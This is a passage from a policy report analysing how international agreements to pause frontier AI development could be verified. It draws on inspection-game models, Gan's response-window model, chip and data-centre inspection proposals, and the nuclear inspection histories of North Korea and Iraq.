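The deterrence calculation at the start of this report assumed a fixed chance of detection. In practice, governments decide how often to inspect, and they may inspect less when they expect to find nothing. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check.

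Suppose a violation of an AI agreement is worth *g* to a state if inspectors miss it and costs the state *F* if they catch it, while complying is worth zero. Inspectors check with probability *q* and never miss a violation when they check. A violator can then expect (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF*, and it is indifferent between cheating and complying when

*q* = *g* / (*g* + *F*).

If *g* and *F* are both 1, the state is indifferent between cheating and complying when inspectors check half the time. If *F* rises to 3, it is indifferent when they check a quarter of the time.

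### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce cheating

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argues that heavier penalties often do not reduce cheating. Expecting them to do so treats inspection as a risk like rain, which does not depend on what people do. Police patrols do depend on how people drive. If everyone obeys the speed limit, patrols waste money and the police cut them. Drivers then speed, the police return, and drivers slow down again. Tsebelis calls the error of ignoring this response the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

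No fixed choice by either side is stable in this game. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. The rate of cheating therefore depends on the inspector's payoffs. Suppose an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and catching a violation raises it by 5. The inspector breaks even when the chance of a violation is one in five, so the state cheats 20% of the time, whatever the value of *F*.

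| Penalty *F* | Cost of an inspection | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Violations that go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% of periods |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 20% | 15% of periods |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% of periods |

In this model, tripling the penalty halves the inspection rate but doesn't change the rate of cheating, so more violations go undetected. Rewards for compliance also lower the inspection rate without changing the rate of cheating. Making inspections cheaper does reduce cheating, because the inspector is then willing to check a state it suspects less.

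Tsebelis accepts that a heavier penalty may reduce violations until the inspector notices the improvement and inspects less often. The players can reach the equilibrium without being good at game theory, as long as each keeps switching to whichever choice has been working better. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) uses two further models and some empirical evidence to defend his result against models of the same contest that give different answers.

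### What changes when inspectors commit in advance

The result depends on the inspector being free to inspect less often. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) consider an inspector that instead announces a strategy and commits to it, which they call leadership. In the example with *F* at 3, the inspector could announce that it will check 26% of the time, whatever it expects to find. Cheating would then bring the state an average loss of 0.04 (0.74 − 0.78), so it would comply every time. With *F* at 1, the inspector would have to commit to checking slightly more than half the time. Heavier penalties therefore help a committed inspector, which can deter cheating with about half as many inspections.

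Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, conclude that under reasonable assumptions a party complies when the inspector announces the inspection procedures beforehand. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, studies an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a random schedule in advance, the inspected party complies for as long as inspections remain. Without that commitment, it would sometimes cheat, even though the inspector would use the same schedule. A state that can count visits knows when the last one is over, so a treaty with a yearly quota, like the INF Treaty, gives inspectors a reason to hold some visits back.

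Keeping such a commitment means paying for inspections every year, even when they find nothing. A treaty body with a permanent staff and a fixed programme of visits can probably do this better than an intelligence agency, which can quietly move its analysts to other work. A government that relies on its own intelligence to police an AI agreement may therefore end up close to the game Tsebelis describes.

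False alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter from a book on data verification by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, notes that both sides want to avoid them. If a complying state faces a 5% chance of wrongful punishment, the required detection rate rises from 25% to 29% when *F* is 3, and from about 3% to 8% when *F* is 30. Harsh penalties therefore reduce the need for inspection less than they first appear to, because they also make an honest state's position worse.

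### How much detection an AI pause would need

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, applies this kind of reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development, which in effect caps AI at the level of the best existing models. A leading country and a following country each choose whether to pause or to advance in secret. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the countries' payoffs himself, without evidence for their values. The results show how the parts of the problem affect one another and are not forecasts.

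Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If both pause, they face a 10% chance of catastrophe, expect to share control equally and lose 0.2 from the delay. The value of cooperation, *C*, is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that breaks out while its rival does not respond gets all the control, but it faces a 20% chance of catastrophe and loses 0.8 from development, so *T*, the value of a successful breakout, is 3.2. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 40% and the value to each, *R*, is 1.0. A country that waits while its rival advances gets only 0.6.

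Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, although both prefer a mutual pause to a race. To change this, the countries pay for monitoring that would detect a secret programme an average of *m* times a month. The response window, *w*, is the number of months between the start of a breakout and the point when a response would be too late. Because detections come at random, the chance of none within that window is e^(−*mw*).

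If a finding comes in time, the other country ends its own pause and the cheat falls back to *R*. If none comes, the cheat gets *T*. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

*C* ≥ e^(−*mw*)*T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*))*R*.

Subtracting *R* from both sides and dividing by *T* − *R* shows that the chance of escaping detection must be no more than (*C* − *R*)/(*T* − *R*). Taking logarithms then gives the monitoring needed:

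*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w*.

With Gan's payoffs, a successful breakout gains 0.7 over cooperation and a detected one loses 1.5, so a detection chance of 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%, is enough to deter. This is the same threshold as in the inspection game. If the window is 12 months, *m* has to be about 0.032 findings a month, which means an average wait of 31 months before a secret programme comes to light.

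Such a low chance of detection is enough because the cheat would lose a lot if the race resumed. The only punishment in the model is that the other side ends its own pause, which Gan chose because a government would want to carry it out. A government that learns its rival is advancing gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. A harsher response, such as sanctions or sabotage, could deter cheating with an even lower chance of detection if the cheat believed it would be carried out, but it might provoke reactions that the model leaves out.

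Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of *m* findings a month costs each country 27*m*, so for a country that gains 1.5 from cooperation, *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Deterrence requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, so both conditions can hold only if the window *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window, below which enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

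A country that is just barely deterred would still succeed in 68% of its attempts to break out. The formula makes cheating not worth the risk, but this protects the other side only if the potential cheater calculates as Gan assumes. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10% with a 12-month window, a government would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the most that either country would accept. Even at that maximum, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

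An ambitious state would also be harder to deter. If a successful breakout were worth 5 to it instead of 3.2, with all else equal, the necessary chance of detection would rise to about 63%. The critical window would be almost 18 months, longer than the window at any point in Gan's example, so no agreement could begin. The case for modest monitoring therefore depends on the rival having limited aims.

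Even if monitoring meets both conditions, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating as well. Good verification makes restraint a reasonable choice for a country that expects its rival to show restraint, but it cannot create that expectation.

### Why the response window shrinks

A correct finding of a violation is of little use if it comes after the violator has gained what it wanted. Verification experts learned to consider this timing during the Cold War. Gan cites a 1989 US government paper on START, the treaty then under negotiation to cut long-range nuclear arms. The paper distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

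In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower gets about 81% of its initial progress by picking up the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn from the leader, so the last part of the catch-up depends mainly on the follower's own research.

Both countries keep adding chips during a pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the power makes research twice as fast. A follower that cheats in the second year starts from the same model as one that cheats on the first day, but has far more computing power to improve it with. Later cheating therefore leaves less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

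| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The window passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement can't hold on these terms. A detection standard that works at the start can fail later even if nobody relaxes it. For example, if the follower broke out at month 12 and inspectors took ten months to find out, they would be more than a month too late.

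The date when cooperation fails depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, while doubling it prevents any agreement. Cooperation fails at month 10.9 if either a government needs two months to restart its programme after a finding or computing power doubles every three months. A promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research, verified along with the pause, would extend cooperation to month 25.5 because it makes compliance safer and so more valuable.

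Rivals that are nearly equal have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because most of its progress comes from its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. Deterring such a follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either side will accept at Gan's baseline price. At half that price, an agreement could at least begin.

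If the two countries have equally capable models, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately, so how long cooperation can last depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes a year's worth of full-speed progress, but it can't start if six months' worth is enough. An agreement between close competitors therefore depends more on cheap, fast monitoring than an agreement between a clear leader and a distant follower does.

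Gan's definition of a successful breakout is open to challenge. He counts the follower as successful when it passes the leader's frozen model, but in his simulation a leader that waits the full 36 months still reaches the final stage of AI development first, at month 39.6. The response window therefore matters as much as he supposes only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it before the leader recovers.

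The threat to resume development can also be too dangerous to believe. The game assumes milder risks than the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a full race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe. Under the scenario's risks, a leader that discovered a violation would at first rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of detection would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after about six months, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. People who think an AI race would probably be fatal have the best reason to want an agreement, but they also have a reason to doubt that ending restraint is a sufficient penalty.

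Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, and that computing power grows at the same pace regardless of the agreement. His monitoring cost covers only resources, not the security risk of being inspected. False findings would presumably make agreement harder, and a relationship that both sides expected to renew could make it easier.

### What inspectors would check

Gan's *m* includes findings from any source. An inspector who visited monthly, with a 3% chance of noticing a secret programme on each visit, would supply nearly all the monitoring needed at the start of the pause. Whether real inspectors could do even that well depends on what they can see.

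*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes beginning with an inventory of AI chips. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that the chips stayed there. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors. Later chips might report their own location, but only if engineers could stop owners from tampering with them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run across many sites.

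An inventory shows where chips are but not what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that each data centre keep a record of its workloads. Inspectors would rerun some of them to test the record, and the operator would show that the computing time not accounted for was too little for a forbidden run. By the report's earlier arithmetic, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 300,000 chip-days. A centre with 20,000 chips has 1.8 million chip-days in a 90-day period, so it would have to account for at least 83% of them. A centre ten times larger would have to account for 98%. If developers can train across several sites, the unexplained time at those sites must be added together.

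Rerunning a rival's workload requires a place where neither government can steal from the other, and Scher and Thiergart think such a shared facility would be difficult to achieve. An alternative is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. The chips could still run finished models, which send out little data, but would struggle to take part in a large training run. This requires physical access to the machines but no access to a company's code, and Scher and Thiergart think it would take only minor changes to existing technology.

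Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine such methods into six layers. They claim that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Their RAND working paper draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and concerns the use of thousands of chips over several months.

| Layer | Claimed strength | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
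| Security features inside chips | The fullest view of what chips do | Unsolved technical problems. Some existing chips might need replacing. |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Possible to add to existing chips | Under development. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware. |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals, with reruns of workloads | Possible to add to existing chips | Under development. Probably requires computing sites that both sides trust. |
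| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, with precedents | Ready to use, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Available with little preparation, but people may lie successfully. |
| National intelligence | Possible without the other state's consent | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check. |

Several weak layers can add up to a useful chance of detection. If two independent layers each had an 18% chance of revealing a breakout within the response window, together they would have a 33% chance, just above Gan's threshold. The layers that rely on people are the most ready for use, but they are probably not fully independent. A state that limited a secret programme to a small, loyal group would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and perhaps its rivals' spying too.

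Most of these methods watch chips that inspectors already know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) separate that task from tracking new chips and from finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models need less computing. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. ASML alone supplies the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them.

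Some proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would also cap chip production. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so such a cap could directly slow the shrinking. But it would have a much greater economic cost than a limit on training runs alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They judge that satellites can usually find a facility with the power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, if nobody is trying to hide it. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect. They can't rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 such chips, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult. The satellite estimate rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may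 be able to see more.

A hidden site matters more under a stricter cap. The bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. At the speed assumed earlier in the report, 10,000 chips would complete 10²⁴ operations in about three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in eight years. A site near the limit of visibility would therefore be a serious problem under the strictest cap and a minor one under the loosest. As better algorithms pushed governments towards stricter caps, inspectors would have to find smaller sites, and Gan's window would also shrink.

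Researchers differ on whether verification could begin now. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed those agreements very soon, although the great majority of the methods they review require years of research first. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a jointly verified centre that can check sensitive records without revealing them.

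The disagreement is largely about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and use physical inspection to make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same chips for secret work, and that a workable scheme has to protect those secrets. They also assume algorithms improve quickly and developers can train efficiently across many small sites. If relations between the United States and China are closer to what Harack and colleagues assume, an agreement signed now would have to rely at first on inventories, people and national intelligence.

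None of these studies works out what should happen after inspectors find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly end their analysis at detection. Baker and colleagues warn that verification tools that can also shut down chips need safeguards, such as requiring several parties to approve any action.

### North Korea, 1992–94

The IAEA's first inspections in North Korea show how a technical success can lead to a political crisis. In 1985, North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, but it did not bring the required inspection agreement into force until 1992. That May, it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, which can be used in bombs, on a single occasion in 1990.

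Samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear complex did not match North Korea's declaration. They indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and might have more than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded special inspections of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites.

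On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. It blamed the IAEA's demand and a large US–South Korean military exercise, which the allies had cancelled the year before but were now holding again. In April the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which in May asked the North to reconsider but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

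The dispute worsened in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel without letting inspectors preserve the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. Washington sought sanctions, and North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang in June reopened negotiations. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal put off the special inspections, and the IAEA never carried them out.

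Inspectors found the discrepancy in North Korea's account within months of arriving, so detection was not the weak point. They had come too late to deter the production itself and could only deter North Korea from lying about it. It lied anyway, probably because it underestimated what the samples would reveal.

Both the deterrence model and the spiral model can explain what followed. On the deterrence model, North Korea cheated, met a mild response and went on to win fuel and reactors. On the spiral model, a demand to enter military sites, made as a hostile alliance prepared to exercise nearby, pushed a frightened government towards leaving the treaty. North Korea's aims at the time are too uncertain to decide between the two models from this case.

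The episode shows how much Gan's model simplifies the response to a violation. In the model, a finding is public and beyond dispute, and the other side can respond simply by resuming its own programme. In 1993 the IAEA had strong evidence but not proof, and North Korea disputed it. Washington also had no obvious way to punish North Korea by ending its own restraint, because the United States already had nuclear weapons. Twenty months passed between the demand for special inspections and the Agreed Framework, nearly three times the critical window in Gan's example.

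## How inspection can threaten the state that is inspected

An inspection thorough enough to confirm that a state is complying may also show its rival how to win a war against it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this danger is a main reason why states so seldom limit their arms by agreement. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state that means to comply could prove it by letting its rival inspect. When North Korea turned the IAEA away from two sites in 1993, it said they were military, a reason that a state might give either because it was hiding plutonium or because it feared what its enemies would learn from the visit.

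### When an agreement can be both verifiable and safe

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A wants to monitor state B, which might arm. In each period A either offers to settle its disputes with B or takes a costly action, such as a war, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to start an arms programme, which has some chance of succeeding in each period. If B starts one, A detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when B has admitted monitors. Under an arms control agreement B refrains from arming, and A gives it better terms in return.

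The numbers here are invented because the model uses general payoffs, and the example leaves out the discounting of future gains. Suppose peace without an arms programme is worth 100 to the two states together. A war today would give A 60 and B 30 and destroy the other 10. An arms programme would cost B 2 and have a 20% chance of success in a period. If it succeeded, B could expect 70 from a war.

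Monitoring first has to catch enough cheating to deter it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Cheating gives B a 20% chance of gaining 40 at a cost of 2, so it is worth 6. In return B risks its reward for complying, which can be at most the 10 that a war would have destroyed. It loses the reward if A detects the programme, and also if the programme succeeds, because the new weapons then become known. B complies when

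10 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ*) ≥ 6,

so A must have at least an even chance of detecting a violation. If its spies and satellites can manage that unaided, the two states can make an agreement without inspectors.

If they can't, B has to admit monitors, and what the monitors learn may help A fight. B could always expel them and arm openly, which would be worth 36 to it (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 − 2). Any agreement B would keep must therefore leave A no more than 64. If inspection makes war worth more than 64 to A, A will prefer to attack, and B will foresee this and keep the monitors out. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement.

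| Inspection | Chance of detecting a violation | Value of war to A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 40% | 61 | No agreement, because B would cheat |
| Thorough | 60% | 63 | Agreement possible |
| Unlimited | 95% | 72 | No agreement, because A would attack |

If thorough inspection raised the value of war to 66 instead of 63, none of the three schemes would work. But if inspection revealed nothing of military use, an agreement would always be possible, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would see the start of any programme, so A would be no worse off than without an agreement, and both states would save the cost of arming.

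The states in this model do not misunderstand each other, so the obstacle resembles the kind of conflict that Van Evera calls tragedy. The obstacle also makes a refusal to admit inspectors weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. Coe and Vaynman prove that without an agreement, B keeps monitors out even though A already knows that B is arming. B has no programme left to hide and keeps them out only to protect its prospects in a war.

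How hard it is to meet both requirements depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Plants that make fissile material are few, large and slow to produce it, so inspectors can monitor them without visiting military bases. Turning that material into bombs takes little space and could happen at many bases, so verifying a ban on that step alone would require far more intrusive inspections. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants also has less to lose from inspections than one whose military runs the plants and whose government conceals the state of the economy.

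### Iraq, 1991–2003

Coe and Vaynman test their argument most fully on Iraq. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the resolution placed the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to declare its programmes in full and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors thought necessary. The inspectors, from the IAEA and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), reported to the Security Council, which could lift sanctions if Iraq complied or authorise force if it did not.

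Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had come very close to building a nuclear one. Inspectors had eliminated most of its prohibited capabilities by the time they left in 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons left, though it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq had also lied for years, and outsiders learned of most of its biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

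While the inspectors worked, the United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him. The CIA placed its own people in inspection teams, and Coe and Vaynman report that it is said to have used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam was also most exposed at the sites that mattered most for disarmament. His palaces were numerous and large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and a search would reveal how his guards protected him. The security organisation that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his safety.

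Iraqi obstruction followed this pattern. Almost all the blocked inspections involved the palaces, the security organisation or similar sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most senior Americans took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that fear for the regime might also explain it. In 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, based almost entirely on presumption. Analysts knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so they did not expect to find direct evidence.

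Scholars disagree about why Saddam let doubt about his weapons persist. The usual explanation is that he wanted Iran to believe he might still have them. Coe and Vaynman reject this, saying no evidence supports it and a good deal contradicts it. *Cheater's Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, stresses how hard it is for a government that has lied to decide how much to reveal. Each new admission confirmed that Iraq had deceived the inspectors before, while continued denial left gaps in its accounts, so neither course ended sanctions. According to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2010), Saddam also assumed that Washington already knew the true state of his programmes. If so, he would have seen American demands for more access as a pretext.

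This case also gives the deterrence model some support. The Foreign Service Journal describes how Iraqi officials would delay inspectors for an hour or two while others cleared a site. Saddam had learned early that the worst consequence would be continued sanctions and very limited strikes. Firmer penalties might have ended such delays at ordinary sites, but at the palaces they would have had to outweigh a risk to his life from letting inspectors in.

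The model explains well which sites Iraq closed. Coe and Vaynman are much less convincing when they claim that, without the security danger, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection and the war would not have happened. A government that planned to restart its programmes had reason to keep inspectors away from the records and scientists it would need. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and the United States still invaded four months later.

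UNSCOM's dependence on foreign governments made the danger worse. Keiger (2006) compares UNSCOM with the Allied commission that inspected Germany in the 1920s, and finds that both suffered from a lack of independent intelligence. Each lasted barely seven years. Inspectors who rely on governments to tell them where to look have to cooperate with those governments' spies, which gives the inspected state good reason to doubt the inspectors' neutrality.

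### The interwar powers and the superpowers

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards where any spy could see them, so the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly, so limits on air forces or armies would have required inspectors to visit.

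France insisted on such visits. Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspection would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". This broadly fits the model, in which inspection harms a state only by helping the rival that monitors it. But the British worried as much about an ally as about an enemy. If France saw how weak Britain was, it would stop trusting the British promise to defend it against Germany.

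American and Soviet officials recognised the problem from the start of the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA reported that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, when satellites could count missile silos. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a case where better intelligence made inspectors unnecessary.

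The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were too small and mobile for satellites alone to monitor. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that worked on stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States proposed permanent monitoring of a single missile plant, and the treaty adopted this. A sensor could identify a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of permitted ones.

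The sensor shows how engineering can reduce the danger of inspection. But the Soviet position changed mainly because political leaders came to see inspection as less dangerous. They concluded that the military was resisting inspectors to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would hardly affect the balance of power. When officials can revise their estimate of the danger so sharply, it is hard to separate the estimate from their politics.

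Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Fear of inspection may not have caused all of this spending, because governments in each setting also disagreed about who should be stronger.

### When rivals accept inspectors

Another account of the INF Treaty centers on the change in Soviet leadership. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and asks why some provide for close inspection while others rely on self-reporting. She argues that governments are more likely to sign agreements when political upheaval in a rival state, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes them less sure of its intentions.

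This uncertainty affects friendly and hostile governments differently. Governments that trust each other can show restraint informally, without paying for monitors. If one of them becomes less predictable, they hedge by putting the arrangement in writing and exchanging some information. Governments that expect each other to cheat sign nothing. If one of them begins to think the other might comply, it may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring in case the other cheats after all.

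Suppose a government believes there is a 90% chance that its rival has strong reasons to cheat, and a change of leader lowers this to 60%. The government still thinks cheating is more likely than not, but it now sees a 40% chance that cooperation would succeed, up from 10%, which may make an elaborate inspection scheme worthwhile. In September 1987, three months before Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty, his advisers argued in a meeting with him about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks such doubts on both sides probably helped to make the treaty possible.

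On this argument, the United States and China would not need to trust each other before admitting inspectors to data centres. But the argument requires upheaval to make each government doubt that the other is hostile, and upheaval could as easily make a government doubt that the other is friendly. Upheaval also does not change the military value of what inspectors would see, so it can lead governments to negotiate without making the inspections safe.

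### How much verification is enough

How much verification is adequate is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have needed to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical expert (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's text, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

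Seismology could not settle how many inspections were needed. Suppose there were twenty ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would visit the right site 15% of the time with three inspections and 35% with seven. By the formula for inspection games given earlier, three inspections would deter a government that stood to lose at least 5.7 times as much from being caught as it would gain from the test. Seven would be enough if the loss were only 1.9 times the gain. To choose between three and seven, Washington had to judge how much Soviet leaders would mind being caught.

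Opponents of a ban could always point to some way of evading it, such as muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how useful it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what would happen to a government caught trying it.

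Daley expects the same dispute over a compute threshold. Governments would have to decide how small an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and how to count a run spread over several sites. Some objections would expose real flaws, and others would be attempts to kill the agreement. He suggests that scientists from both countries test possible methods together before negotiating positions harden. The scientists who prepared the monitoring system for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did this, but it took them two decades.

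### Why data centres are hard to inspect safely

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley also draws on, use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect a violation. That access reveals more about things the agreement doesn't cover if the technology is widely used.

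Missiles in silos look unlike anything civilian and serve one purpose, so they are good candidates for arms control. Warships are also easy to recognise, and although navies use them for many purposes, outside observation is often enough to monitor them. Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they are separate from the rest of the economy, so governments can open them to inspectors at modest risk. Biotechnology is difficult because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

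A large AI data centre resembles a missile silo from outside because it is a big installation that draws a lot of power, but civilian and military projects may share the same cluster, as in biotechnology. Daley observes that checking its chips and workloads for compliance could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

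Governments could expose fewer secrets to inspectors by keeping military work out of the centres that train large models. A cruder approach would be to ban very large clusters altogether. Any such cluster would then be a violation, and nobody would have to examine its workload. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and checked compliance from outside. No government would have accepted that, and few would now give up large data centres to make verification easier.

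### When knowing a rival's progress changes the race

Each side may also learn from inspection how far the other has got. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the effect of such knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

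In a two-team version of the model, each team regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster, and capabilities are set at random between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, the model implies full safety and no disaster. If each knows only its own, the average risk of disaster is 33%. If both know both capabilities, it is 42%, because the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If a leader ahead by 0.3 chose a safety level above 0.3, the follower could win by taking no precautions.

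Governments already know a good deal about their own programmes, so the effect of inspection would resemble the rise from 33% to 42%, much smaller than the total increase. Inspection may also have no effect. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the average risk is 67% whether or not the teams know about each other.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reach a less pessimistic conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, a lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large advantage. When teams learn about a rival's progress, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close compete harder and neglect safety. In a typical race, the researchers don't find that this information makes disaster more likely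 overall.

These are models of races without a treaty, so they don't show what inspection would do under a cap that both sides kept. But they give a reason to limit what inspectors report. If the United States and China are nearly level, reporting only that each has stayed below the threshold is safer than reporting how close they are to each other.

### Better analysis and better spying

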